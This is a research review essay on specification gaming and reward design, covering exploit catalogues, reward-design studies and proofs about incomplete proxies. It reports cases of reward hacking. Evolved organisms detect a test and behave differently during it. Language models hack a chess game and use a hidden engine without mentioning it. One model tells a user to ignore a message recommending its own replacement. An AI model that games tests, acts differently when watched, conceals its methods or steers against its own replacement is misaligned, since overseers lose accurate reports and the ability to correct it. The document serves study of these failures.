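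In one case, the exploit depended on what the organisms could observe. Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. The system paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the organisms had evolved to recognise the test's fixed inputs and stop copying during the test. Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. The organisms evolved to perform, only some of the time, the tasks that sped up copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could copy faster afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by tracking each organism's family line in the normal environment.

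These organisms needed only a cue that distinguished the test from the rest of their lives. A richer observation is more likely to contain such a cue, though removing this one changed the exploit without ending it.

An exploit can also use less information than the intended solution. In one experiment, neural networks had to learn which foods were poisonous from the rewards and punishments for eating them. The researchers presented food and poison in strict alternation, so the successful networks ignored most of their sensory input and did the opposite of what the last reward indicated. Presenting the items in random order fixed the problem.

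### Learned world models

Some agents train inside a world model, a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next in an environment. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent in a world model of a video game where monsters shoot fireballs. The agent found a way of moving that, in some attempts, kept the model's monsters from shooting. Sometimes a fireball began to form and then vanished as the agent moved. In 2017 Nikhil Mishra and colleagues had described a similar problem, in which planners chose routes through the parts of the environment that the model predicted least accurately.

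A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted return, which is the true return plus the model's error, so it tends to choose plans that the model overestimates. Suppose a model correctly predicts 10 points for each of 99 plans and wrongly predicts 15 for another that is really worth 2. The planner will pick the worst of the 100 plans, even though the model is right about the other 99.

More actions mean more plans, and so more chances that one of them has a large error in its favour. A richer observation gives the model more to predict, but an error in predicting the colour of a wall does no harm unless it changes the predicted return or the agent's choices. The cases on the list don't separate the effect of more actions from that of richer observations.

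### What a list without a denominator can prove

The catalogue shows that gaming is possible in very different systems. Of the 69 cases in the later copy, 26 involve evolutionary methods, 29 reinforcement learning (five of them with learned rewards), and seven language models. The catalogue also supports Krakovna's reply to people who would just close the loophole. Krcah, the physicists and Ofria each closed one, and evolution then produced solutions that exploited another. But patches often work. Sims eventually got creatures that moved without breaking the laws of physics, and GenProg's users ended up with repaired programs.

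The list cannot show how often specification gaming occurs, because it does not record how many agents trained on the same task without finding an exploit. Its growth from 30 cases to 69 also does not show that gaming became more common. If researchers ran ten times as many experiments over those years, the share with a reported exploit would have fallen.

The way cases reach the list also distorts it. Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection, and Krakovna credits some of the spreadsheet's popularity to its being fun. A robot that drives backwards is more entertaining than a controller that slightly overuses its brakes. Lehman and colleagues also say that researchers usually treat such failures as a nuisance, fix them and leave them out of their papers. The list may therefore overrepresent strange exploits and miss most ordinary ones.

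Some entries are also questionable. The catalogue cites only a later paper for the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball. The overpowered weapons in the game Elite Dangerous seem to have come from a networking fault, and there is no sign that a program was pursuing a score. For Bing's threats, the later copy lists the misspecified goal as predicting the most likely next word, which would cover almost anything a language model does wrong.

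The systems in the catalogue differ in too many ways to reveal a trend with scale. The bicycle agent worked from a few numbers and the Q\*bert player from a screen, but they also differed in their task, their learning method and how careful their designers were. Recent entries involve larger models partly because researchers now use larger models.

Measuring a rate requires running the same task many times and counting every run. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) did this with language models in eight settings in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. Some settings included a control. In one, a model sorting a user's email found a message recommending that the user replace their email assistant, which was the model itself. The researchers measured how often the model told the user to ignore the message, then subtracted how often it did so when the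 message was about replacing a different assistant. Every frontier model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings.

They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. Part of the increase may reflect greater skill, since some earlier models struggled to get far enough on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat.

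Even counts of specification gaming leave its relation to capability unclear. Rogero cites two reports in which more capable models generally gamed more often, though each had one model family as an exception, and a third report in which more capable models gamed less.

### Which surprises count as gaming

Anyone counting cases of specification gaming must also decide what to include. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action if it scores highly and the model's developers or users did not intend it. This definition leaves open how to establish what the developers or users intended.

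Two cases in Lehman and colleagues' collection show the difficulty of telling valid solutions from exploits, since both robots got around a physical limit. In the first, researchers used an evolutionary algorithm to find the fastest way for a six-legged robot to walk with each combination of how much each foot touched the ground. They thought walking with no foot contact was impossible, but the robot flipped over and walked on its elbows. Lehman and colleagues class this as a valid solution. In the second, researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how it would move a box without grasping it. The robot learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open, and then held on. This spoiled the experiment, and the collection lists it among the exploits.

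Krakovna and colleagues accept that there is no objective dividing line. They place the Lego trick at one end of a spectrum and a move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo at the other. The move astonished experts and helped AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol.

With language models, the dispute is also about what the instructions meant. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 often hacked the game by default, while the older GPT-4o did so only after being told that normal play would not work. Critics objected that the prompt told the model to win and to look around, and gave it access to everything, so the model could reasonably have concluded that editing a game file was allowed. Defenders replied that the models probably understood the request equally well and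 differed in how much they cared about following it.

In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) tested the effect of wording by repeating an earlier experiment in which OpenAI's model Astra played against a strong chess program. The prompt described the task as an evaluation of "your ability to play chess" in which only a win would score. A chess engine was available on the same machine. Astra used it in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never mentioned the engine in its final answers.

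Hoang then linked the phrase "your own ability" to a short definition saying that judgements and decisions had to come from the model's own thinking. Astra read the definition, did not use the engine in any of the five games, and lost them all. Five games is a small sample, but if the wording had made no difference, the chance that the only five games played without the engine would all be in this group is about 1 in 53,000.

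Next, Hoang tried 41 versions of the prompt, three times each, and then tested the five most promising in ten new games each. None of these prompts explicitly banned the engine.

| Wording | Games with engine use |
|---|---|
| "Your ability" in the original prompt | 20 of 20 |
| "Your own reasoning" in place of "your ability" | 1 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
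| Linked definition: "Your own ability means reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| Linked definition: "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

Hoang concludes that the original prompt was ambiguous. A model trained to use tools could plausibly count the tools available to it as part of its ability, and failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking a rule. On this reading, the 20 games are weak evidence that Astra cheats.

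Brendan Long, replying to Hoang, took the same result as a warning. Hoang could try many wordings and keep the one that worked, but someone using a model for real work has to know in advance that it will do what they mean. If that depends on a word or two, the user can't rely on the model, whatever it understood.

The two readings are compatible because Hoang asks whether the model broke a rule it understood, while Long asks whether people can safely give it instructions. A win always scored 1 point and any other result scored 0, so using the engine always offered the best chance of a high score. Yet when given a clear definition, Astra didn't use the engine and lost. The faulty score was therefore not enough to produce gaming here, and how often a model games a task depends on the instructions as well as the score.

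## From 2017: how designers write and check rewards

The catalogue of specification gaming lists faulty rewards but doesn't explain how people came to write them. From 2017 on, researchers also studied which mistakes reward designers make and whether software could catch those mistakes.

### A written reward as evidence

A designer usually adjusts the reward until the agent behaves well in the few situations the designer has in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that an agent should therefore treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and trust that evidence only in situations like the ones the designer considered.

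In their example, a robot has to reach a target. Its designer expects the terrain to be dirt and grass, and writes a reward for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the reward includes no penalty for it. A robot that optimizes this reward as written will drive through lava whenever that route is shorter.

The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of grass squares crossed. Let w̃ be the weights the designer wrote and w\* the weights that express what the designer wants. Let φ̃ be the average feature totals the robot collects in the training world when it plans with w̃. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write weights that work well in that world:

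P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β w\*·φ̃).

The product w\*·φ̃ is the true return of the robot's behaviour in training. The number β expresses how good the designer is at writing rewards. If β is zero, the designer might have written anything, and if it is large, the designer almost always writes one of the best available rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights w are the true ones:

P(w\* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

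Here P(w) is the probability the robot assigns to w before it receives the written reward, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ̃) over all the rewards the designer could have written.

The training world has no lava, so the lava total is zero for every possible behaviour. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both exp(β w·φ̃) and Z(w), and affects neither. If the robot's initial beliefs about the different weights are independent, its belief about the lava weight does not change. The robot does learn something about grass from the written reward, because the designer saw how it behaved around grass.

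This uncertainty helps only if the robot uses it when it plans. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 points and each move subtracts 1. The direct route takes six moves, two of them onto lava, and the route around the lava takes ten. The robot assigns equal probability to three lava weights.

| Points per lava square | Return of the direct route | Return of the way round |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 10 |
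| 0 | 14 | 10 |
| +10 | 34 | 10 |
| Average | 14 | 10 |
| Worst case | −6 | 10 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot consider the reward functions its designer might have intended and choose the route with the best worst-case reward across them, because a robot that maximises the average reward still drives through the lava.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on grid maps. The training map was 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test map added lava, which covered 5 per cent of it. The cautious robot ran into lava far less often than one that took the written reward literally. It also coped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors always agreed in training, but in the test one of them misread lava as the target. The robot went to the real target, where both sensors agreed.

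A harder version replaced the terrain labels with 50 numbers per square, none of which marked lava. The researchers fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target, so the reward for a lava square was arbitrary. The cautious robot still avoided lava. All the methods did much worse when the reward had fewer inputs and depended only on a classifier's label of each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no category for lava and could easily label a lava square as the target.

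The robot's caution also makes it avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold it has never seen before. The method assumes that some weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward, which is unlikely if the features are raw colour values. The researchers supplied the rewards themselves, so no human designer took part.

Later work tried to get better evidence from designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has people write a separate reward for each environment instead of one reward for all of them. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for environments where the current reward might go wrong, so that the designer can revise it. The most useful environments often looked easy. In one, the simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. The designer in these tests was also simulated and always knew the true reward.

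### Rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues proposed eight sanity checks and applied them to 19 published papers. They studied ten of the papers closely, mostly by writing to their authors. Failing any of the first four checks indicates a fault in the reward, while failing any of the other four is a warning.

| Check | Result |
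|---|---|
| Reward shaping that may change the best policy | 13 of 19 papers used shaping, and 2 more arguably did. Of these, 8 were among the ten studied closely, and none of the 8 discussed a guarantee that it was safe |
| Ranking outcomes differently from people | 7 of 9 rewards ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Accepting too much risk | 9 of 9 accepted more crashes than a drunk teenage driver has |
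| A loophole that agents have learned | No blatant cases, one mild one |
| Valued outcomes missing | Not counted |
| The same outcome counted twice | Not counted |
| Design by trial and error | 8 of the 8 whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with one that never leaves its parking space. One of the rewards came with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used. This reward gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 points for each km/h of speed gained. It subtracts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, and 2 points for being fully on the pavement or fully in the other lane.

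Suppose the route is 1 kilometre long and the car reaches 60 km/h. A car that swerves fully into the other lane and crashes at the halfway point gets 500 points for distance and 3 for speed, and loses 2 for leaving its lane and 0.00002 for the damage, for a total of about 501. The parked car gets 0, and a car that arrives safely gets 1,003. The penalty for wrecking the car equals the reward for a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress. Under Pan and colleagues' classification, this is misweighting, because the reward does include collisions.

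An agent trained on this reward would still rather arrive than crash. The trouble comes when it has to weigh the risk of a crash, which is the subject of the third check. One paper's reward for crossing an intersection gives totals of 0.8 for a successful crossing, −1 for waiting until time runs out, and −10.1 for a crash halfway. Crossing and waiting are equally good when the chance p of success satisfies

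0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1,

which gives p = 0.835. So the reward favours crossing even if almost one attempt in six ends in a crash.

Under the strictest of the nine rewards, a car that crashed about once per kilometre would still be acceptable. Knox and colleagues estimate that this is 2,000 times the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 or 17. By the same arithmetic, the CARLA reward would need a crash penalty of about 2 million points to rule out cars that crash more often than those drivers. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real safety standards don't apply.

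A designer might answer that a large penalty would stop the agent from learning to drive. An untrained agent crashes so often that staying parked is its best choice. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training, but they did not test either idea.

The comparison with a parked car takes only a few minutes, but someone has to think of making it. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that checking by hand whether a reward encourages any undesired behaviour is impractical for a task as complex as driving.

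### What experts did with four numbers

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92 per cent had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people, mostly graduate students, design rewards this way. All 30 had research experience or advanced training in reinforcement learning.

Each participant had an hour to train an agent on a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh, Lewis and Barto had used in 2009. As before, the true score was the number of steps the agent spent without hunger, this time out of 200. The agent had a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it still could not eat while thirsty. Participants set four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst, and also chose the learning algorithm and its settings.

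Booth and colleagues computed the best policy under each submitted reward and checked whether that policy achieved the best possible true score. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the rewards passed, but only 47 per cent passed when they were in opposite corners, so 53 per cent of the participants had submitted a reward that failed in some layouts. This fits Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' view that a written reward is reliable only in some of the situations where it will be used. The test covers only the best policy, so a reward could pass and still rank other outcomes wrongly.

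The most common cause of failure was that participants rated each situation separately and forgot that the agent adds up the ratings over time. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and set these values:

| Situation | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry only | 0.3 |
| Thirsty only | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. That earns 0.3 at nearly every step, while an agent that goes to eat may become thirsty and then lose a point at every step of the walk back. About 83 per cent of the participants rated situations in this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. Nearly all (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true score alone.

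Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which here means tuning a reward to one algorithm so that it works worse with others. They retrained agents on each participant's final reward with three standard algorithms, and counted that reward as overfitted if an earlier one by the same person did clearly better with any of the three. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their rewards. In one case, the same algorithm scored 138,092 over all of training with an earlier reward and 1,031 with the final one.

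That percentage depends heavily on the definition of "clearly better", which was a margin of 20,000 points over 5,000 episodes, or only four of the 200 steps in each episode. The test tried several earlier rewards with three algorithms, so it might count even a participant who had chosen sensibly. It also ignored which algorithm the participant had chosen.

Booth and colleagues' computer experiments are better evidence. They trained agents on 5,196 rewards for the same task with a discount factor of 0.99, then repeated this with 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings of the rewards was 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. One reward gave 0.1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 for everything else. Its average true score was between about 5,000 and 20,000 with a discount factor of 0.99, and between 87,000 and 102,000 with 0.8. The agent's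 observations were the same in both cases. A designer who changes the algorithm or its settings may therefore need to check the reward again.

### Scoring a reward against human rankings

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the comparison of outcomes into a score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person looks at pairs of behaviours and says which is better or that they are equal. A program then works out which one the reward favours in each pair. The score is

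(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, Q the number on which they disagree, X the number that only the reward ties, and Y the number that only the person ties. It runs from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete disagreement. The CARLA reward agrees with people that arriving beats both crashing and staying parked, but it ranks crashing above staying parked. It therefore scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33.

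The pairs can also include gambles. Suppose a reward gives 10 for arriving, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing. A car that arrives nine times in ten and otherwise crashes has an expected return of 4, so it ranks above the parked car. A person who prefers the parked car to this gamble but accepts the rest of the ranking agrees on five of the six pairs, for a score of (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Changing the crash reward to −100 lowers the gamble's expected return to −1, and the score rises to 1.

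The designer can compute this score without knowing the true reward. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based bonuses don't change it in tasks that never end, if all the behaviours have the same distribution of starting states.

They tested it with 11 practitioners, who had to choose between candidate rewards for the food-and-water task. Seeing the score made participants 41 per cent more successful at picking rewards that trained good policies, compared with seeing only the reward functions. It also reduced the mental effort they reported by a factor of 1.5, and 82 per cent of them preferred having it. The study judged success by how well the trained agents performed, which is a better test than another rating of the reward. But the study was small, and participants chose between existing rewards instead of writing their own. A reward can score 1 and still favour an exploit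 if nobody included that exploit among the behaviours to compare.

### Language models that write reward code

In 2023, Yecheng Jason Ma and colleagues presented Eureka, a system that has a language model write the reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) follows one run in which a simulated robot arm had to press a button. The language model wrote eight reward functions, and Eureka trained an agent on each for a million steps. The best agent pressed the button in 89 per cent of attempts and the worst never did. Eureka kept the best agent's reward function and showed the language model how each part of it, such as the reward for reaching the button, had changed during training. The language model then wrote a revised version, and the cycle repeated.

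Eureka automates the trial and error that Booth and colleagues observed. It selects rewards by the agent's benchmark score, so someone must already have written a measure of success. Any fault in that measure will influence which reward Eureka keeps.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that had to walk up to a package and push it to a target. Under Eureka's reward, it threw the package there, which counted as a success. The paper's own system, RDA, uses a vision-language model, GPT-5, to split the instruction into subtasks and write several rewards. GPT-5 then uses videos of the resulting agents to score them from 0 to 1 on each subtask and describe what went wrong, and it rewrites the best reward.

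In one round, the humanoid pushed the package by leaning on it with its torso, while its hands barely touched it. Because of this low hand contact, the model changed the code to multiply the reward for forward movement by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. A humanoid that used only one hand, or neither, then received no reward for moving the package.

Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the rewards that came with the benchmarks. They measured success with the benchmarks' own test of whether the agent completed the task. They measured alignment by having another language model, GPT-4.1, rate from videos how well the agent had followed the instruction.

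| Tasks | Measure | Benchmark's own reward | Eureka | RDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 tabletop tasks | Success | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 12 tabletop tasks | Alignment | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Success | 0.08 | slightly above RDA | 0.42 |
| 4 humanoid tasks | Alignment | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |

On the humanoid tasks, RDA's only advantage is in alignment, which is itself a proxy. RDA revises its rewards until the videos pass one language model's check, and a second model from the same company then grades the result. If both models fail to detect the same flaws, the alignment score will be too high.

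*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested such scores against human judgement. Two of its authors watched videos of agents trained with several of these methods and rated whether each agent had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally. The study is small, but the two raters agreed well on completion, with a correlation of 0.83. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark score was 0.78 for the robot arm tasks, but only 0.36 for tasks where a robot assists a patient and 0.26 for the humanoid.

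Nine of 67 trained humanoid agents earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's reward, and the raters found all nine unnatural. To rule out training as the cause, the researchers wrote simple controllers by hand. One hopped along facing backwards and another rocked in place, and both earned about as much as the trained agents, so the fault was in the benchmark's reward.

In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One agent scored well on the benchmark but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain. Video doesn't show force, so a model that judges behavior from video may miss this. The people who compared video clips for Christiano and colleagues would have missed it too.

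Further rounds of revision brought smaller and smaller gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that this is because most generated rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights. If so, repeated revision should be better at fixing misweighting than at adding something the reward left out. However, RDA added the hand-contact rule, so larger repairs are possible when a judge can see the problem.

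### Comparing imagined outcomes

Eureka and RDA both train agents many times, which is impractical if a simulation is slow or the agent acts on real patients. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) presents EARS, a method that designs the reward without training any agents. Two language models, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and agree on a few measurable features. For pandemic lockdown rules, these might be the share of people in critical condition, the strictness of the rules and the hospital capacity.

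EARS then generates outcomes by picking a random total for each feature within a plausible range. A person or a language model compares two outcomes at a time, for example few critical cases under a long strict lockdown against more cases under looser rules. The answers determine the weights. Each pair differs in at most two features, which should make it easier to judge, and EARS picks the pairs whose answers are most uncertain.

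The tests used three simulations from Pan and colleagues' experiments. The agent's observation has 312 numbers in the pandemic task, 96 in a task where it gives insulin to a patient with diabetes, and 50 in a traffic task. Each task had two known reward functions that served in turn as the true reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model a written description of the goals and had it answer the comparisons. When the true reward for the insulin task put health first, EARS reached a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of 0.85, compared with 0.27 for a reward that a language model wrote directly from the same description. EARS also did better in most of the other cases, but it did worse in one version of the traffic task.

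EARS did much worse when it generated values for the whole observation rather than just the few agreed features. This is evidence that a large input makes it harder to learn a reward from comparisons, at least when the compared situations are random. But the features had been chosen in a discussion about what matters, so the number of inputs was not the only difference.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured how closely each finished reward's ranking of 500 behaviours matched the true reward's ranking. The behaviours came from agents trained on the true reward, and the study did not train any agents on the finished rewards. An agent trained on the EARS reward might behave quite unlike any of the 500 examples, and the test can't show how the reward would score that behaviour. The study also used no human judges, so it is unknown whether people can sensibly compare outcomes that may be physically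 impossible.

### Tasks with many valued attributes

Most real tasks involve more than hunger and thirst. Knox and colleagues list eight things that matter in driving:

- progress towards the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obeying the law
- fuel
- wear on the vehicle
- the passengers' experience
- effects on everyone outside the car

Each is hard to measure. If progress is measured as the share of the route completed, which is a natural choice, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same on average as one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the second taxi.

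Designers also have to combine the measures. A weighted sum of eight attributes requires seven exchange rates between them. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every attribute in money, since some prices already exist. In 2020, for example, the US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million. Using money would help set the weights, but someone would still have to measure each attribute. A weighted sum may also be the wrong form, for instance if a trip counts as a success only when the car arrives without hitting anything.

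None of these studies varied the number of valued attributes while keeping the rest of the task the same, so we can only infer that designers make more mistakes when a task has more of them. This seems likely, because every attribute adds a measure and a weight to get wrong, and about half of Booth and colleagues' participants failed on a task with a single valued outcome. But the participants had only an hour, and a company building a car would spend far longer on its reward.

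We also infer that the newer tools will help less with attributes nobody has thought of. Muslimani and colleagues' score can reveal a missing attribute only if the sample behaviours differ in it and the person judging them notices the difference. RDA depends on what a video shows, and EARS depends on what its two language models discuss. In the scratching task, a limit on force would be easy to add because the simulator can measure force, but someone first has to realise that the robot might press too hard.

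## From 2020: proofs about rewards that leave things out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when an agent will interfere with things that the designer left out of its reward. Their model, which they first presented in 2020, contains only the things a person values, a limit on how much of them can exist together, and an agent that improves some of them. It has no pixels, sensors or learning algorithm.

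### Why an omitted attribute suffers

In this model, each state of the world has L numerical attributes. The true reward of a state, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call its utility, rises with every attribute. The proxy rises with J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L, and ignores the others. It can weight those J attributes in any way.

The attributes share a limit, so once the world reaches it, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The agent moves through the possible states and eventually maximizes the proxy.

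The first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed room to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This alone does not make the outcome bad, because a floor might be acceptable. The second theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. For every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below every level u.

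The proof extends the same trade. Among the states with utility of at least u, one has the highest proxy value. From that state, the agent can still lower the omitted attribute to raise a counted one, which takes the proxy above its value in any state with utility of at least u. An agent that keeps raising the proxy must therefore end up with utility below u. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the set of states with utility of at least u is not closed and bounded for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that an agent can maximise while utility keeps returning to at least u.

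For example, suppose four attributes share a budget of 8, none can fall below 0.01, and utility is the sum of their natural logarithms. Each doubling of an attribute adds the same amount to utility, so its first units matter most. The proxy adds up only the first three logarithms. The table shows an agent that starts from an equal split.

| Fourth attribute | Each of the other three | Proxy | Utility |
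|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.08 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.54 | 2.54 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.06 |
| 0.1 | 2.63 | 2.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 2.66 | 2.94 | −1.67 |

Most of the harm comes from the last step, which adds 0.03 to the proxy and lowers utility by 2.27. If the floor were one millionth, the agent would gain another 0.004 on the proxy, and utility would drop to −10.87. If the floor were 1, the agent would stop at the second row and do little damage.

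If the agent had started with 1, 1, 1 and 5, utility would have risen from 1.61 to 2.77 before falling. Anyone who checked early would have concluded that the proxy worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell get a similar rise and fall in a model of a recommender system where utility depends on advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system optimises only two of them.

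In the following example, the loss of utility depends on how many attributes the designer leaves out. With 100 attributes, a budget of 200 and one attribute omitted, utility falls by 4.3, about the same as the 4.4 lost in the table. With 50 of the 100 omitted, it falls by 230. The theorem does not imply that caring about more attributes makes the loss larger.

### When attributes do not compete

The argument holds only if the attributes draw on a common resource. If each of the four attributes had its own budget of 2, lowering the fourth would free nothing for the other three, so the agent would have no reason to lower it. The agent would also have no reason to protect it, so the attribute could still fall by accident.

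In Amodei and colleagues' example, keeping the vase intact competes with speed, whereas the duplicate payment requests in Abrich's tests earned no extra reward. Attributes can also help each other. For example, careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and clearer, so rewarding either quality may improve the other.

The loss also depends on how the attributes combine into utility. If utility in the budget example were the sum of the four attributes, the agent could reduce the fourth to almost nothing and utility would stay at 8. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that large losses follow when the utility gained from a little more of an attribute, divided by the budget it uses, falls as the attribute increases. They call this ratio the attribute's sensitivity. In the logarithmic example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by its amount.

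### Freezing attributes or updating the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. In the first, the agent keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. This can be safe but useless. If the attributes start at 1, 1, 1 and 5, the agent has to leave the fourth at 5, and it cannot improve on the equal split of the remaining 3 units among the other three. The agent would also need to know which attributes to keep constant, the difficulty that Amodei and colleagues found with penalties for side effects.

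In the second remedy, a person watches the agent and regularly replaces the proxy or switches the agent off. This fails if the agent wastes resources, because the agent might destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which lowers an omitted attribute only as far as it needs to. If the proxy contains the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, small improvements in the proxy also improve utility.

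In the example, when the four attributes are at 1, 1, 1 and 5, their sensitivities are 1, 1, 1 and 0.2. A proxy made of the first three attributes is therefore right at first, and stays right until all four reach 2. The person has to stop the agent at that point, so the agent must not change the world faster than the person can react.

Combining the remedies reaches the best possible state. At each step, the proxy contains only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent keeps the others unchanged. If the four attributes start at 5, 1, 1 and 1, balancing the 5 against one of the 1s gives 3, 1, 1 and 3. Two more such steps bring all four to 2.

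These results support updating a reward during training, and they fit Ibarz and colleagues' finding that reward hacking persisted only when they froze people's feedback. But the person in the model always knows how much every attribute matters and just can't put them all into one proxy, so the results don't help with an attribute that nobody has thought of. Inverse reward design offers some protection in that case, because the agent tends to avoid unfamiliar things.

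### Proxies that can never mislead

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume a particular kind of world, but Skalse, Howe and colleagues considered any environment with finitely many states and actions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They asked a stricter question, which was whether a proxy could differ from the true reward without ever ranking one policy above another that earns more true reward.

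They call a pair of reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may fail to distinguish two policies that the true reward ranks. It may not reverse them.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. If the proxy gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom but none for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

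The first proxy stops being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot cleans the attic six times in ten and does nothing else, while another cleans the attic five times in ten and always cleans the kitchen. On average, the proxy gives the first robot 0.6 points and the second 0.5, while the true reward gives them 0.6 and 1.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that picks actions with chosen probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. A designer can double the proxy or add potential-based bonuses, since neither changes the ranking. Outside the constant-return case, any change to the ranking means that some switch between policies raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

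The reason is geometric. Each policy has a list of visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its return is the sum of these counts multiplied by the rewards, so each reward function defines a direction in which return rises fastest. If two reward functions rank policies differently, their directions differ, and some small change in the counts raises return under one and lowers it under the other. Such a change is possible because the full set of stochastic policies has room for small changes in every direction.

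The result still holds when the agent is limited to the set of all policies within some small margin of the best return, or to policies that are nearly but not quite deterministic, because both sets still allow such steps. It fails for finite sets, such as the 65,536 fixed rules in the eight-square boat race. Skalse and colleagues prove that for a finite set and any true reward, some unhackable proxy ranks the policies differently without tying them all.

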